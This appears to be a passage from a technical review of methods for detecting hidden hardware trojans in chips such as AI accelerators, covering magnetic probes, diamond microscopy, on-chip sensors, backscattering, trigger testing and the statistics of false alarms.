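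The survey also covers work by Fuller and colleagues, who detected a change as small as one logic element moving to a neighbouring position. Their software identified 13 versions of a design with 100 percent accuracy on one FPGA and 99.8 percent across ten FPGAs of the same family. So a coil can pick up tiny differences, and these can remain detectable despite variation between chips. But the software was trained on labelled examples of the versions it had to identify, and nobody can supply such examples for an unknown trojan. In a third experiment, by Chen and colleagues, software recognised always-on trojans every time and triggered ones 92 percent of the time.

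### Imaging with diamond

A quantum diamond microscope measures a whole area at once, so nothing has to move. The inspector lays a square of diamond, usually 4 or 5 millimetres wide, on the chip. The face touching the chip contains many nitrogen-vacancy centres, where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom in the crystal. The centres glow red under a green laser, and the glow dims when a microwave signal near 2.87 gigahertz matches their natural frequency. A magnetic field splits that frequency into two, which move apart by 56 hertz for every nanotesla. A camera films the glow while the microwave signal sweeps across this range, so each pixel measures the field at one spot. The centres point in four directions, so software can calculate all three components of the field.

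The microscope is slow compared with a coil. Turner and colleagues needed about 5 minutes for each of the four directions with the circuit on, and the same again with it off, for a total of about 40 minutes. Each camera exposure lasts several milliseconds, so the image shows the average current over millions of clock cycles. However, the image includes steady leakage current, which a coil does not detect.

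Ashok, Turner and colleagues first tested the instrument on trojans in 2022, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*. They used a better diamond and microwave signal, which made it four times as sensitive. By the square-root rule, this made measurements 16 times faster, and an image took 1 to 5 minutes. The team removed the packaging from an FPGA and took 80 images of each design, with pixels about 6 micrometres wide. Software then grouped the images without labels showing which designs contained a trojan.

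The researchers built triggers of different sizes without any payload, to imitate trojans that hadn't activated. Against a simple clean circuit, the software made no mistakes with a trigger made of four or eight small counters, but it missed every image of a trigger with two. It also missed every image of a 16-bit comparator and 64 percent of the images of a 32-bit one. Detection also depended on how often the trigger switched. The software always detected one circuit at full speed but missed it in 91 percent of images when its input changed a quarter as often. Accuracy was 87 percent for the larger triggers and 77 percent for all of them.

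Ashok and colleagues also tested five standard trojans from a public collection in an encryption circuit, and report detecting triggers as small as 0.5 percent of the circuit's logic. That limit comes from a single trojan whose trigger lay outside the diamond's field of view. The software detected the change in the wiring that supplied the trigger, but missed 27 percent of the trojan's images and put 13 percent of the clean ones in the wrong group. The next smallest triggers made up 1.9 percent of the logic, and the software missed none of their images.

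These experiments used one opened FPGA, and the team left variation between chips for a later study. The percentages also don't carry over directly to an accelerator. The hypothetical block makes up 0.00005 percent of its chip, but a sharp image only has to separate it from nearby circuits. The sharpness of the image depends on how close the diamond can get to the circuits.

In *Hardware Trojan Detection Potential and Limits with the Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2024), Lenz, Perryman and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE estimated the current of single transistors and of a standard trojan in several generations of chips, and compared it with the microscope's sensitivity. They concluded that moderate measurement times would be enough for a wide range of chips. The calculation assumes a distance of 10 micrometres, which usually requires opening the chip. At that distance the hypothetical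 block's field would be about 4,700 nanotesla, against 0.9 at 1 millimetre. Making up the difference by averaging would take about 27 million times as long. Lenz and colleagues also point out that averaging stops helping once the noise falls to the level of the magnetic noise in the surroundings, unless the inspector shields the instrument.

They also tested whether the microscope could detect brief activity. On an FPGA thinned until the diamond was about 80 micrometres from the circuits, they switched on ring oscillators for 0.1 milliseconds during each 20-millisecond exposure. The microscope still detected the oscillators, although they were active only 0.5 percent of the time. A trojan that acts for a microsecond once a day would leave no comparable trace in the averaged signal. Lenz and colleagues call for further experiments on whether the microscope can find trojans through a package.

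The size of the diamond is another limit. Growers have made diamonds about 10 millimetres wide, but they are expensive and prone to cracks. Covering an 800-square-millimetre die with a 4-millimetre diamond would require 50 positions. Taking 80 images at each, as Ashok and colleagues did, would take between three days and two weeks. Engineers looking for faults can often narrow the search first. Bisgin and colleagues placed their diamond where an infrared camera had shown a hot spot on a faulty phone chip. A dormant trojan, however, may not warm its surroundings noticeably.

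It isn't clear that a diamond microscope beats a good coil at finding trojans. Ashok and colleagues report that the finest commercial coils resolve 60 micrometres, while the microscope resolves 5 to 10 on an opened chip. They also compared their measurements with an earlier coil study, using the same formula for how far an infected design differs from a clean one. For a trojan that was active in both studies, the difference was 1.88 with the coil and 1.50 with the microscope. The chips and implementations weren't the same, so this is weak evidence, but sharper images don't automatically make a trojan easier to detect.

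### Sensors built into the chip

The most direct way to reduce the distance is to put the coils inside the chip. Wang, Panoff and colleagues at the University of Florida did this in 2024 in *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*. They laid 36 wires in one direction and 36 in the other in the top two metal layers of an encryption chip, with an electronic switch at each of the 1,296 crossings. Closing some of the switches joins pieces of wire into a coil, so the chip's controller can change the coil's position, size and shape. A single coil around the whole chip would lose much of its signal, because small current loops inside it send field lines both up and down through it, and these cancel.

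The researchers ran the 65-nanometre chip at 33 megahertz with 16 overlapping sensing areas. It contained four trojans, which made up between 1.1 and 7.6 percent of the logic. When the team activated one, new frequencies appeared at 48 and 84 megahertz in the signal from the coil above it. The signal from a corner coil with no trojan beneath it hardly changed. Detection took fewer than ten traces and less than 10 milliseconds. The sensor array added 5 percent to the chip's area.

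Wang and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 41 decibels for the array and 14.3 for an external coil. The array's ratio is about 22 times higher in voltage, so by the square-root rule it would need about 1/470 as many traces. Much of this advantage depends on the choice of coil. They estimate 34 decibels for the best commercial coil, which is 100 micrometres wide, and this reduces the array's advantage in voltage to a little over a factor of 2. They also count the whole encryption circuit as the signal, so the ratio doesn't measure how well a trojan stands out from the circuits around it.

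| Sensor | Resolution | Distance from the circuits | Test chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving coil | 60 micrometres at best; at least the distance in practice | Usually the thickness of the package | FPGA (Balasch and colleagues) | Located an 80-bit comparator by comparison with a clean design |
| Diamond, opened chip | 5–10 micrometres | About 10 micrometres | FPGA (Ashok and colleagues) | 87% accuracy for larger triggers; missed most small ones |
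| Diamond, intact chip | About 500 micrometres | About 500 micrometres | FPGA (Turner and colleagues) | Distinguished known patterns of activity; no trojan tested |
| Built-in coils | One of 16 areas | Micrometres | 65-nanometre encryption chip (Wang and colleagues) | Detected four trojans, all active |

Built-in coils work under a heatsink and can monitor a chip throughout its life, which no laboratory scan can do. But the array detects a trojan only once it is active. An alarm within 10 milliseconds could limit the damage from a circuit that leaks data, but it would be of little use against a kill switch, since the owner would notice the dead chip anyway.

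The array also requires trust in the company that designs it. Wang and colleagues consider two attackers, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks and a dishonest factory. The supplier can't interfere with the coils because the designer adds them after the supplier has finished. If the factory tampers with the coils, the designer can notice wrong test readings, or open a chip and compare the top two layers with the layout. The designer could also have another factory make those layers. In every case the designer is honest, knows what the array should look like and interprets its readings.

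A dishonest designer could leave a gap in the array above the trojan. The designer also controls the circuits that select the coils, and could rig them to output the signal from a neighbouring area, or a stored signal, when someone tries to scan the trojan. Opening the chip might expose a missing coil, but a false connection could be in the transistor layers far below. Wang and colleagues recommend that the system send out only processed results, because raw traces could help someone steal encryption keys. This makes matters worse for a buyer who distrusts the designer, because the buyer then has to trust the processing too.

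Even genuine sensors with raw outputs could not rule out a hidden circuit, because the buyer would still rely on the designer to say what normal readings look like. If every chip contains the same hidden circuit, the normal readings include its field. The buyer could hold an independent coil over the package and compare its readings with the sensors', but an external coil blurs together everything within about a millimetre, so a false reading from one small area could pass unnoticed.

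## Finding logic that stays dormant during the scan

A kill switch may stay dormant from the day a chip leaves the factory until someone uses it. During that time, a scan can pick up the trigger checking for its condition, but not the payload running. Passive listening is weakest against dormant trojans because it depends on current, and they draw very little.

Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, measured how much harder a dormant trojan is to detect than an active one. They recorded the field around an FPGA running an encryption circuit, with and without a trojan. When they set the alarm threshold so that no clean recording exceeded it, they detected 70 percent of the recordings with an active trojan but only 15 percent of those with a dormant one. When they lowered the threshold enough to detect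 every dormant case, half of the clean recordings also set off the alarm.

An attacker can further reduce a dormant trojan's emissions with power gating, which cuts the supply to a block of circuits while it is idle. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan that uses power gating and showed that it could escape side-channel detection while dormant. Some part of a trojan must stay powered to recognise the trigger condition, but that part can be much smaller than the whole.

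### How a reflected signal reveals a circuit

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used backscattering. They sent a steady radio wave, called the carrier, at the chip and measured the reflected signal. RFID tags also communicate by backscattering. A tag switches its antenna between two circuits that reflect different amounts of the reader's signal, and the reader decodes the changes, so the tag doesn't have to generate a signal of its own.

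Ordinary logic gates do something similar by accident. When a gate's output is 1, some of its transistors connect the output to the power supply, and when it is 0, others connect it to ground. The two groups rarely match exactly, so the gate's impedance changes with its output. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to an alternating signal, and it includes the effects of capacitance and inductance as well as resistance. It determines the share of the wave's amplitude that the chip reflects:

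Γ = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀)

Z is the chip's impedance at the probe, and Z₀ is the probe's own impedance. If both are 50 ohms, nothing reflects. If switching raises Z by 0.1 ohms, Γ becomes about 0.001, and a 1-volt wave produces a 1-millivolt reflection.

When gates switch back and forth at a frequency f, the reflection of a carrier at frequency f₀ grows and shrinks at the same rate. Multiplying the two oscillations gives

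cos(2πf₀t) · cos(2πft) = ½ cos(2π(f₀ + f)t) + ½ cos(2π(f₀ − f)t)

The reflected signal therefore contains two new frequencies, one on each side of the carrier. Nguyen and colleagues checked this with a ring of memory cells that switched at 900 kilohertz under a 3.031-gigahertz carrier. Signals appeared 900 kilohertz above and below the carrier, and when the team raised the switching rate to 1.2 megahertz, the signals moved to 1.2 megahertz above and below it.

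A dormant trojan changes the reflection because its trigger must connect to active wires. Each connection adds capacitance to a wire in the legitimate circuit, which changes the impedance there whenever the wire switches. The trigger's own gates also switch as the data change. Zajic's 2020 presentation on the method, *Supply Chain Protection & Verification Through EM Side-Channel Signature Analysis*, describes the trigger circuitry as small but active. The payload affects the reflection much less. When Nguyen and colleagues cut one payload to half and then a quarter of its size, the measurements hardly changed.

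The inspector's transmitter supplies the signal's energy, so the signal's strength doesn't depend only on the trojan's current. Doubling the carrier's amplitude doubles the change in the reflection, even though the trojan draws no more current. This change also lasts longer than the short burst of current a gate draws when it switches, because the gate's new impedance lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. Short bursts spread their energy into high frequencies, where measurements are noisier.

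But a stronger carrier also strengthens the reflection from the legitimate circuits. The trojan's signal rises above the receiver's noise but doesn't become a larger share of the total reflection.

### What backscattering has found

Nguyen and colleagues measured the reflected signal at the first 35 multiples of the encryption circuit's 20-megahertz clock frequency. They divided each amplitude by the one before it. Moving the probe slightly further away weakens all the amplitudes by about the same factor, so the ratios barely change. This removes much of the need to match the probe's height from chip to chip. The software then added up how far the 34 ratios differed from a clean chip's average, and raised an alarm if the total was larger than the clean chip's usual spread.

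The team trained the software on one Cyclone V FPGA with a clean design and tested it on nine others. They used three trojans, whose triggers made up 0.27 or 0.28 percent of the encryption circuit. The software flagged all 540 measurements of dormant trojans and none of the 180 clean ones. It also made no mistakes with six trojans in two simpler circuits, where the triggers made up 1.3 to 1.7 percent of the logic.

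However, the 180 clean measurements came from only nine boards. A method that wrongly flagged one clean board in ten would still have a 39 percent chance of flagging none of the nine.

The researchers designed the trojans to be hard to find. They laid out the infected circuit first and then deleted the trojan to create the clean version, so the trojan fitted perfectly into a gap next to the wires it monitored. Moving the trigger further away made it easier to detect because the connections were longer. They also shrank a trigger that compared 128 bits of input with a secret value. A 64-bit version, at 0.15 percent of the circuit, was still detected every time without false alarms. A 32-bit version, at 0.08 percent, was much harder to detect.

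Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) provided stronger evidence about variation between chips in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*. They loaded 100 FPGA boards at random with clean or infected designs, and their software sorted the boards into groups without a reference chip. It separated clean from infected boards perfectly for nine dormant trojans, and also when the team reduced one trigger to 0.19 percent of its circuit. An inspector would then open one chip from each group to find out which group was infected.

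Nguyen and colleagues expect the method to work on custom chips too, because the reflection depends on the relative change in impedance. That dependence is a problem on an accelerator, where the hypothetical hidden block of 40,000 transistors makes up only 0.00005 percent of the chip. The smallest trigger in the 2020 tests had a share 3,800 times larger. If a probe could limit its view to 1 square millimetre, the block would make up 0.04 percent of the transistors there. That is half the share of the 32-bit trigger that was hard to detect in 2019, and only part of the block would be active.

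Clock speed is another obstacle. Measuring 35 multiples of a 20-megahertz clock requires a bandwidth of 0.7 gigahertz, but a 1.5-gigahertz clock requires more than 52 gigahertz. An inspector could slow the accelerator's clock if the firmware allows it. Slowing the clock degrades backscattering less than it degrades passive listening, because a gate's impedance changes by the same amount in every cycle, regardless of the cycle's length.

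### Shields and stopped clocks

Backscattering also works better than passive listening through thin shields. Awal and Rahman repeated their shielding test with a carrier between 5 and 6 gigahertz, where their shields block less. Software recognised the running program 72 percent of the time through copper, and 89 and 85 percent through the two layered materials, compared with 59 to 70 percent for passive listening. The paper's text gives about 99 percent for backscattering, but its results table gives these lower figures.

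The experiment didn't include a trojan, and a solid lid would be harder to penetrate than these shields. The wave would have to enter and leave through gaps around the lid, so the reflection would reveal little about where a circuit is.

A related method works even if no part of the trojan switches. In *Silicon Echoes*, Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues (2023) stopped the clock of a 28-nanometre FPGA, sent sine waves into its power supply and measured the reflections. Powered transistors add capacitance to the supply even when they aren't switching, so extra ones change the reflection. At low frequencies, the voltage regulator and circuit board dominate the reflection. Small circuits on the die show up better at higher frequencies, and the team found trojans most clearly near 1.66 gigahertz.

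The three trojans made up 1.8 to 2.9 percent of an encryption circuit. The largest trojan's peak difference from the clean design was 26 times the peak difference between two sets of measurements of the clean design. The researchers also compared this trojan across three boards, using software that allows for small frequency shifts between chips. Every infected design differed more from the clean ones than the clean ones did from each other.

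On an accelerator, the inspector would need direct access to the power supply and a way to stop the clock. Mosavirik and colleagues also assume the inspector has a reference chip or an accurate simulation and can turn off power gating, but the inspector can't count on turning it off if the attacker controls it. The main supply of the FPGA on the test boards had no decoupling capacitors, which steady the voltage. An accelerator has many, and the experiment doesn't show how they would affect the result. Placing a heatsink on the FPGA also changed the reflection, so an inspector would have to use identical cooling for every chip.

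Both methods also become weaker if the trojan connects most of its logic to the active circuits only after activation.

### Trying to set off the trigger

A tester can try to activate a dormant trojan instead of looking for it, but the number of possible triggers makes this difficult. Trying all 2^64 values of the secret 64-bit number in the earlier example would take 585 years at a billion tries per second.

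If every chip contains the same trojan, the owner of a large data centre can divide the search for its trigger among many chips, which makes the search more feasible. But the attacker can double the search by adding one bit to the trigger, which takes only a few gates.

| Length of secret number | One chip, a billion tries per second | 10,000 chips | Backscattering test on an FPGA (Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) |
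|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4 seconds | Under a millisecond | Much less reliable |
| 64 bits | 585 years | 21 days | Detected every time |
| 128 bits | 10²² years | 10¹⁸ years | Detected every time |

The two approaches partly complement each other, because a trigger small enough to escape backscattering may be short enough to find by brute force, as long as the tester can send every possible number past it. An attacker can weaken this trade-off with a trigger that fires only after four particular 32-bit numbers arrive in a row. Such a trigger needs connections to only 32 wires, but there are as many possible sequences as there are 128-bit numbers. In 2019, backscattering detected triggers that respond to a sequence, but each made up at least 0.28 percent of its circuit.

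A timer is hard to trigger during a test because the tester can do little to speed it up. At 1.5 gigahertz, a 57-bit counter takes about three years to run out. But its lowest bits switch constantly, which makes it easier to find with a scan. One of the trojans that Nguyen and colleagues detected every time was a counter of this kind.

No search will find a trigger that requires a valid digital signature, provided the signature scheme is sound. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can calculate for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a common 256-bit scheme, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being valid. Opening the chip might let a tester recognise the checking circuit, but wouldn't help them set it off. A secret number has to be somewhere in the circuits that check for it, whereas a chip that checks signatures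 needs only the public key.

Checking a signature takes more logic than a simple comparison, which gives a scan more to detect. But an accelerator already has logic for checking the signatures on its firmware, so a trojan may be able to reuse that logic and add only a few gates of its own.

### Testing for rare events

Many triggers in the research literature are less extreme and wait for an unusual event inside the processor, such as an arithmetic overflow that coincides with a memory access error. Testers have better ways to look for these than trying random inputs. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for buyers of ready-made processors who have neither the design files nor a reference chip.

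The method starts with an open-source processor that uses the same instruction set as the purchased one, or a similar set. The researchers ran ordinary programs on a simulation of this processor and noted which internal signals rarely changed or rarely took one of their two values. Software traced each of these signals back to the instructions that affect it, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a short program to trigger the rare change or value. If the program failed, the model received the error report and tried again. The buyer then runs the finished programs on the purchased processor, on the assumption that processors with the same instruction set share many rare events.

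Hasan and colleagues simulated two other open-source designs, Marocchino and PicoRV32, and bought no chips, although they call their targets off-the-shelf processors. The programs triggered 253 of 304 rare events in Marocchino (83 percent) and 86 of 101 in PicoRV32 (85 percent). For single-bit signals, "rare" meant that the signal took its less common value in at most 5 percent of clock cycles. The programs did worst in the parts of Marocchino that fetch instructions and access memory. Many events there need long programs that jump between distant parts of memory, and the language model tended to write small loops.

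These figures cover triggers that respond to a single event. Hasan and colleagues also combined events to imitate triggers that need several in sequence, and the programs set off about 60 to nearly 100 percent of these combinations, depending on the part of the processor. In both cases, they counted potential trigger events and didn't insert complete trojans to see whether a buyer would notice the payload.

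COVERT could expose a trojan triggered by an obscure processor state. It would help little with one triggered by a secret number or a signature, because knowing the instruction set doesn't reveal which number the attacker chose. Applying it to an accelerator would also require an open design similar enough to the chip, and Nvidia doesn't publish one for its data-centre GPUs. The buyer also can't see the internal signals on a real chip, so they can't confirm that a program has triggered the intended event.

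The programs might still be useful as workloads for a scan. Even if they don't fully trigger a trojan, they could make more of its gates switch than ordinary software does.

### Looking for faint traces in ordinary recordings

Software may also be able to detect a dormant trojan from recordings in which people can't see any difference. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) tested this with power traces, which record the current a whole chip draws over time. The traces came from a public dataset recorded on an FPGA that ran a standard encryption circuit with one of eight trojans. Each trace covers one encryption and contains 2,500 samples.

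A small repeating signal is hard to see in such a trace but can stand out once the trace is split into its frequencies. The software first performs this split, which gives 1,251 values per trace. It then divides the values into 79 groups of neighbouring frequencies and passes the groups to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer can detect patterns within a group and relationships between distant groups, such as signals at several multiples of the same frequency.

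Average accuracy was 89.6 percent for dormant trojans and 92.3 percent for active ones, where guessing would score about 50. Accuracy on individual dormant trojans ranged from 77 to 100 percent. The network did best with a trojan that contains a counter and a code generator, both of which run all the time. It is dormant only in that it hasn't begun to leak the encryption key. The network did worst with a trojan that leaks the key through tiny changes in leakage current, with no regular switching to detect.

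Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each trojan, using about 14,000 labelled traces, and tested it on other traces of the same trojan from the same chip. An inspector has no labelled traces of an unknown trojan. The paper also uses "disabled" for dormant trojans when describing the dataset but for the clean class when describing the training, so it is unclear whether the comparison traces came from a design without a trojan or from one whose trojan was switched off.

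All the traces for each trojan came from a single FPGA, so the dataset doesn't capture real differences between chips. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026), another paper on power traces, warns that process variation can mask the changes a trojan causes. Senevirathne and Rezaei simulated this variation by distorting the test traces. Accuracy for dormant trojans fell to 84 percent at 15 percent distortion and to 80 percent at 20 percent.

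The trojans in the dataset don't much resemble a small kill switch in a large chip. They are all designed to leak a key, and several include circuits that generate a signal for this purpose, which a kill switch doesn't need. The test trojans are also far larger relative to their surroundings. Two of them make up about 2 percent of the encryption circuit in the backscattering studies, 40,000 times the hypothetical block's share of an accelerator. A power trace always includes the current of everything on the same supply, whereas a probe can be held close to one part of the die. Senevirathne and Rezaei list magnetic recordings, custom chips and trojans that the network hasn't seen before as future work.

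## Deciding whether a difference is a trojan

No two chips give exactly the same readings, even when both are free of trojans, so an inspector has to decide how large a difference counts as evidence of hidden circuitry. Inspectors usually use a statistical test. They reduce each scan to a score, such as the total difference between the measured and expected fields, and flag the chip if the score exceeds a threshold.

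### Detection probability and false alarms

The detection probability is the share of infected chips that the test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean chips that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection probability is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

In a large shipment, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag many more clean chips than infected ones. A test with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate flags about 100 of 100,000 clean chips. If the shipment also contains 10 infected chips and the test detects 9 of them, it flags about 109 chips in total, and each has only about an 8 percent chance of being infected.

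If every chip carries the same hidden function, even a weak test could in theory reveal it when run on many chips. If the test flags 0.1 percent of clean chips and 0.2 percent of chips with the function, it would flag about 200 in 100,000 instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 20 or 30. But the inspector would have to know that the rate for clean chips is 0.1 percent and not 0.2 percent, which is hard to establish without clean chips to test.

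A field map adds to the problem because it tests many places at once. If each point on a 3,600-point grid has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, a clean chip produces 3.6 false alarms on average, and only about 3 percent of clean chips pass. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole chip at 0.1 percent, the rate at each point can be at most 1 in 3.6 million, which puts the threshold about five standard deviations above the clean average. The threshold can be somewhat lower in practice because neighbouring points partly measure the same currents, but every extra frequency or workload tested raises it again.

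Ngo, Exurville and colleagues (2015), in *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements*, describe the decision with two bell curves. The scores of clean chips form one curve with standard deviation σ. A trojan adds a fixed amount μ to every score, so infected chips form a second curve of the same shape, further along the scale. If the threshold lies halfway between the two peaks, the share of trojans missed equals the share of false alarms:

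P = ½ − ½ erf(μ / (2√2 σ))

Here erf is the error function, used to calculate areas under a bell curve. The result depends only on μ/σ, the ratio of the trojan's effect to the normal spread of the scores.

### Why averaging doesn't remove process variation

Part of the spread is random noise, which differs each time the inspector repeats a measurement. The rest is process variation, the small physical differences between chips made from the same design. Transistors on one chip may switch slightly faster or leak slightly more than those on its neighbour, and they do so in every repetition. If σₙ is the noise in one trace and σₚ the spread between chips, the spread after averaging n traces is

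σ² = σₚ² + σₙ²/n

If the noise is 10 percent of the reading and the spread between chips is 1 percent, averaging 100 traces reduces the total spread to 1.4 percent. Averaging 10,000 traces reduces it to 1.005 percent, but no amount of averaging can reduce it below the 1 percent spread between chips.

More averaging can even cause false alarms if the test allows only for noise. Balasch and colleagues, who located the 80-bit comparator with a coil, compared fields with Welch's t-test, according to Vutukuru and colleagues. For n traces from each of two chips with similar noise, the test calculates

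t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(2σₙ²/n)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average readings. A large t means that noise is unlikely to explain the difference. If two clean chips differ by 1 percent and the noise is 10 percent, t is 0.7 with 100 traces and 7 with 10,000. The second result is overwhelming evidence that the chips differ, but they differ only because no two chips are identical.

Other researchers have used this variation to recognise individual chips. Vutukuru and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ahmed and colleagues loaded the same ring oscillator onto four FPGAs of one family and eight of another. Each chip had its own recognisable signature. In a later test, heating chips on a hot plate for two weeks, equivalent to about four years of ageing, lowered the oscillators' frequencies. A used accelerator may therefore differ from a new one even if neither contains a trojan.

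Ngo and colleagues measured how much process variation matters for trojan detection. They first loaded a clean encryption circuit and an infected one onto the same 65-nanometre FPGA and averaged 1,000 recordings of each. The infected circuit was clearly distinguishable, while two clean recordings were almost identical even though the team had switched off the equipment and reloaded the circuit between them.

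The researchers then repeated the test on eight FPGAs of the same model, using a socket so the coil stayed in place when they changed chips. Their three trojans monitored 32, 64 or 128 signals inside the encryption circuit and stayed dormant throughout. For each chip, they calculated how far its field differed from the average of the eight clean recordings, then added up the peaks of that difference. With a halfway threshold, they estimated they would miss 26 percent of the smallest trojans and 5 percent of the largest.

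Those figures come with equally high false-alarm rates. The same bell curves also give the detection probability at stricter thresholds:

| Trojan's share of the circuit | Detected with a halfway threshold | False alarms with a halfway threshold | Detected at 0.1% false alarms | Detected at 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 26% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0% | 83% | 17% | 12% | 0.9% |
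| 1.7% | 95% | 5% | 58% | 16% |

A halfway threshold for the largest trojan would flag 5,000 of 100,000 clean chips. Reducing that to one false alarm would mean missing about five in six infected chips. The last two columns are rough, because eight chips provide little evidence of how often extreme readings occur. They may also be optimistic, because the team compared the eight clean recordings with their own average. A ninth clean chip would typically differ from that average by about 13 percent more than the original eight did.

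On an accelerator, the hypothetical block of 40,000 transistors adds 0.04 percent to the current that a probe picks up from 1 millimetre away. If clean chips vary by 1 percent, a test that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them would flag only 0.11 percent of infected chips. To detect 58 percent of infected chips at the same false-alarm rate, the inspector would have to reduce the variation to about 0.012 percent.

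One way to correct for process variation is to use amplitude ratios. Nguyen and colleagues used them to allow for the probe's distance, and they should also help when a chip simply draws more current than its neighbours. They don't cancel differences that affect some frequencies more than others.

Factories also build small test structures, called process-control monitors, to check how the transistors turned out. An inspector with those readings could adjust the expected field for each chip. *LASCA* (2020), a paper on detecting trojans through signal delays, points out that the monitors track the variation between chips only roughly and don't capture the behaviour of different gates and metal layers. The readings also come from the manufacturer, which may itself be under suspicion.

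### Reference chips

A reference chip most directly shows what to expect from a clean chip. The inspector assumes that the reference is clean and that other clean chips differ from it only by normal process variation. A single reference chip is a poor basis for a threshold because its own peculiarities affect every comparison. The difference between two individual chips varies √2 times as much as the difference between one chip and the true average. For the largest trojan in Ngo and colleagues' test, using one reference chip instead of the true average would cut detection from 58 to 22 percent at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate.

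If every available chip carries the same hidden function, the method fails completely, because an infected reference chip makes all the others look normal.

Software trained on examples has the same weakness if its "clean" examples come from an infected chip. In *HT-EMIS*, Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the magnetic field of an encryption circuit and reported that it detected previously unseen trojans in 98.7 percent of test cases. They ran the circuit on a Spartan-6 FPGA and measured its field with a coil fixed to the frame of a 3D printer, near the centre of the chip. They used 16 standard trojan designs and one of their own. They recorded 4,000 traces of the clean circuit and, for each trojan, 1,000 traces in each available state (active or dormant).

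The network learned 29 labels for trojans in particular states and one for the clean circuit. It identified every known trojan and its state correctly. To test it on unseen trojans, the researchers left some trojans out of the training data and counted a detection whenever the network gave those trojans' traces any label except "clean". The 98.7 percent figure appears in the abstract. The main text reports no misses among the standard trojans when the network trained on the full dataset, and a 10 percent miss rate for one trojan in a smaller test with seven trojans.

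An accuracy score can hide false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with simpler software, one simpler network averaged 79 percent accuracy across the trojan classes but wrongly flagged every clean trace.

A larger problem is how Wang and colleagues inserted the trojans. They added them to the source code, and design software then produced a new layout. Nguyen and colleagues had tried this in 2019 and rejected it because the software moved most of the circuit, which made any trojan easy to detect, whatever its size or activity. Wang and colleagues attribute their own results to such changes. They compared images of the layouts and found that the network tended to confuse an unseen trojan with the known trojan that had the most similar layout.

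The score therefore largely measures how well the network detects a rearranged circuit. A factory that wanted to hide a trojan would leave the rest of the chip in place, as Ngo and colleagues did when they put theirs in unused parts of the FPGA. If a designer or a supplier of circuit blocks adds the trojan to the source code, the layout may well change, but every chip will have the changed layout, so there is no clean chip for comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard trojans may change the layout more than many others would. They propose altering a layout step by step to find the smallest change that a network can detect.

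### Simulations from the design files

An inspector who has the design files can calculate the expected field instead of measuring it on a reference chip. He and colleagues did this in 2017, as Vutukuru and colleagues describe. Their model adds up the switching at each moment t:

R(t) = Σ Dᵢ (Pᵢ ⊕ Qᵢ)

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the states of the i-th storage cell or logic table before and after that moment. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so only parts that switch contribute. Dᵢ is the number of other circuits the part drives, used as a proxy for the current the part needs. The researchers compared the frequencies in the simulated and measured signals and detected all the trojans in about 11 test designs.

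Nguyen and colleagues object that the team used only one FPGA board and only active trojans, so the result doesn't cover process variation or dormant circuits. An improved 2020 version by He and colleagues allows for different inputs and no longer needs an always-active trojan. But a model of this kind still leaves out much of the physics, such as the path each current takes through the power wiring.

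In another simulation experiment covered by Vutukuru and colleagues' survey, Kacmarcik and colleagues predicted the backscattered signal of three circuits without modelling noise or the connecting wires. By comparing the predictions with measurements, they identified the right circuit 95 percent of the time. The circuits were a chain of inverters, a 4-bit counter and an encryption engine, which differ far more than an accelerator with a small trojan differs from one without it. A simulation of 80 billion transistors would have to be accurate to much better than one part in 2,500 to reveal the hypothetical block.

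Simulation assumes that the design files describe the chip the designer meant to build. If they do, it works even when the factory has altered every chip, because it doesn't need an unaltered chip for comparison. A dishonest designer could leave the hidden function in the files, where a reviewer might find it, but the simulation would include the function's electromagnetic field, so the scan wouldn't show it as a difference. The designer could instead hand over files without the function. The real chip would then differ from the simulation, but the scan would expose this only if the simulation were accurate enough.

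### Other chips from the same batch

An inspector without a reference chip or design files can look for chips that differ from the rest of their batch. The method assumes that some chips in the batch are clean and that a trojan sets infected chips apart more clearly than process variation does.

The 2020 backscattering test by Nguyen and colleagues, which sorted 100 FPGA boards without a mistake, shows how such a comparison works. The team measured the signal from each board at 40 multiples of the clock frequency and calculated the ratios between neighbouring measurements. Software reduced these ratios to the 10 or 12 combinations that accounted for almost all the variation, so each board became a point in 10 or 12 dimensions. It then divided the points into six clusters, deliberately more than the number of designs present, and merged clusters whose centres were close together. If more than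 one cluster remained, the software flagged the batch as containing different circuits.

For one trojan, boards lay an average of 5 or 6 units from the centre of their own group and 22 or 23 from the centre of the other. This suggests that process variation between these FPGAs had little effect on the ratios. Vutukuru and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues got similarly good results with a passive probe, separating clean and infected circuits across five FPGAs of one family.

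But every batch that Nguyen and colleagues tested contained both clean and infected boards, so the experiment doesn't show how often the software would split an entirely clean batch into two groups. The researchers expected some clusters to arise from differences in production. An order for accelerators might combine chips from several production runs, and each run could form its own group, which would mean opening more chips.

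If every chip carries the same hidden function, the software finds a single group, as it should for a clean batch. Nguyen and colleagues designed the method for dishonest factories and planned for this case, so the inspector still opens one chip from the group and compares it with the trusted design. All the evidence about whether there is a trojan then comes from the opened chip, and the scan shows only that the others resemble it.

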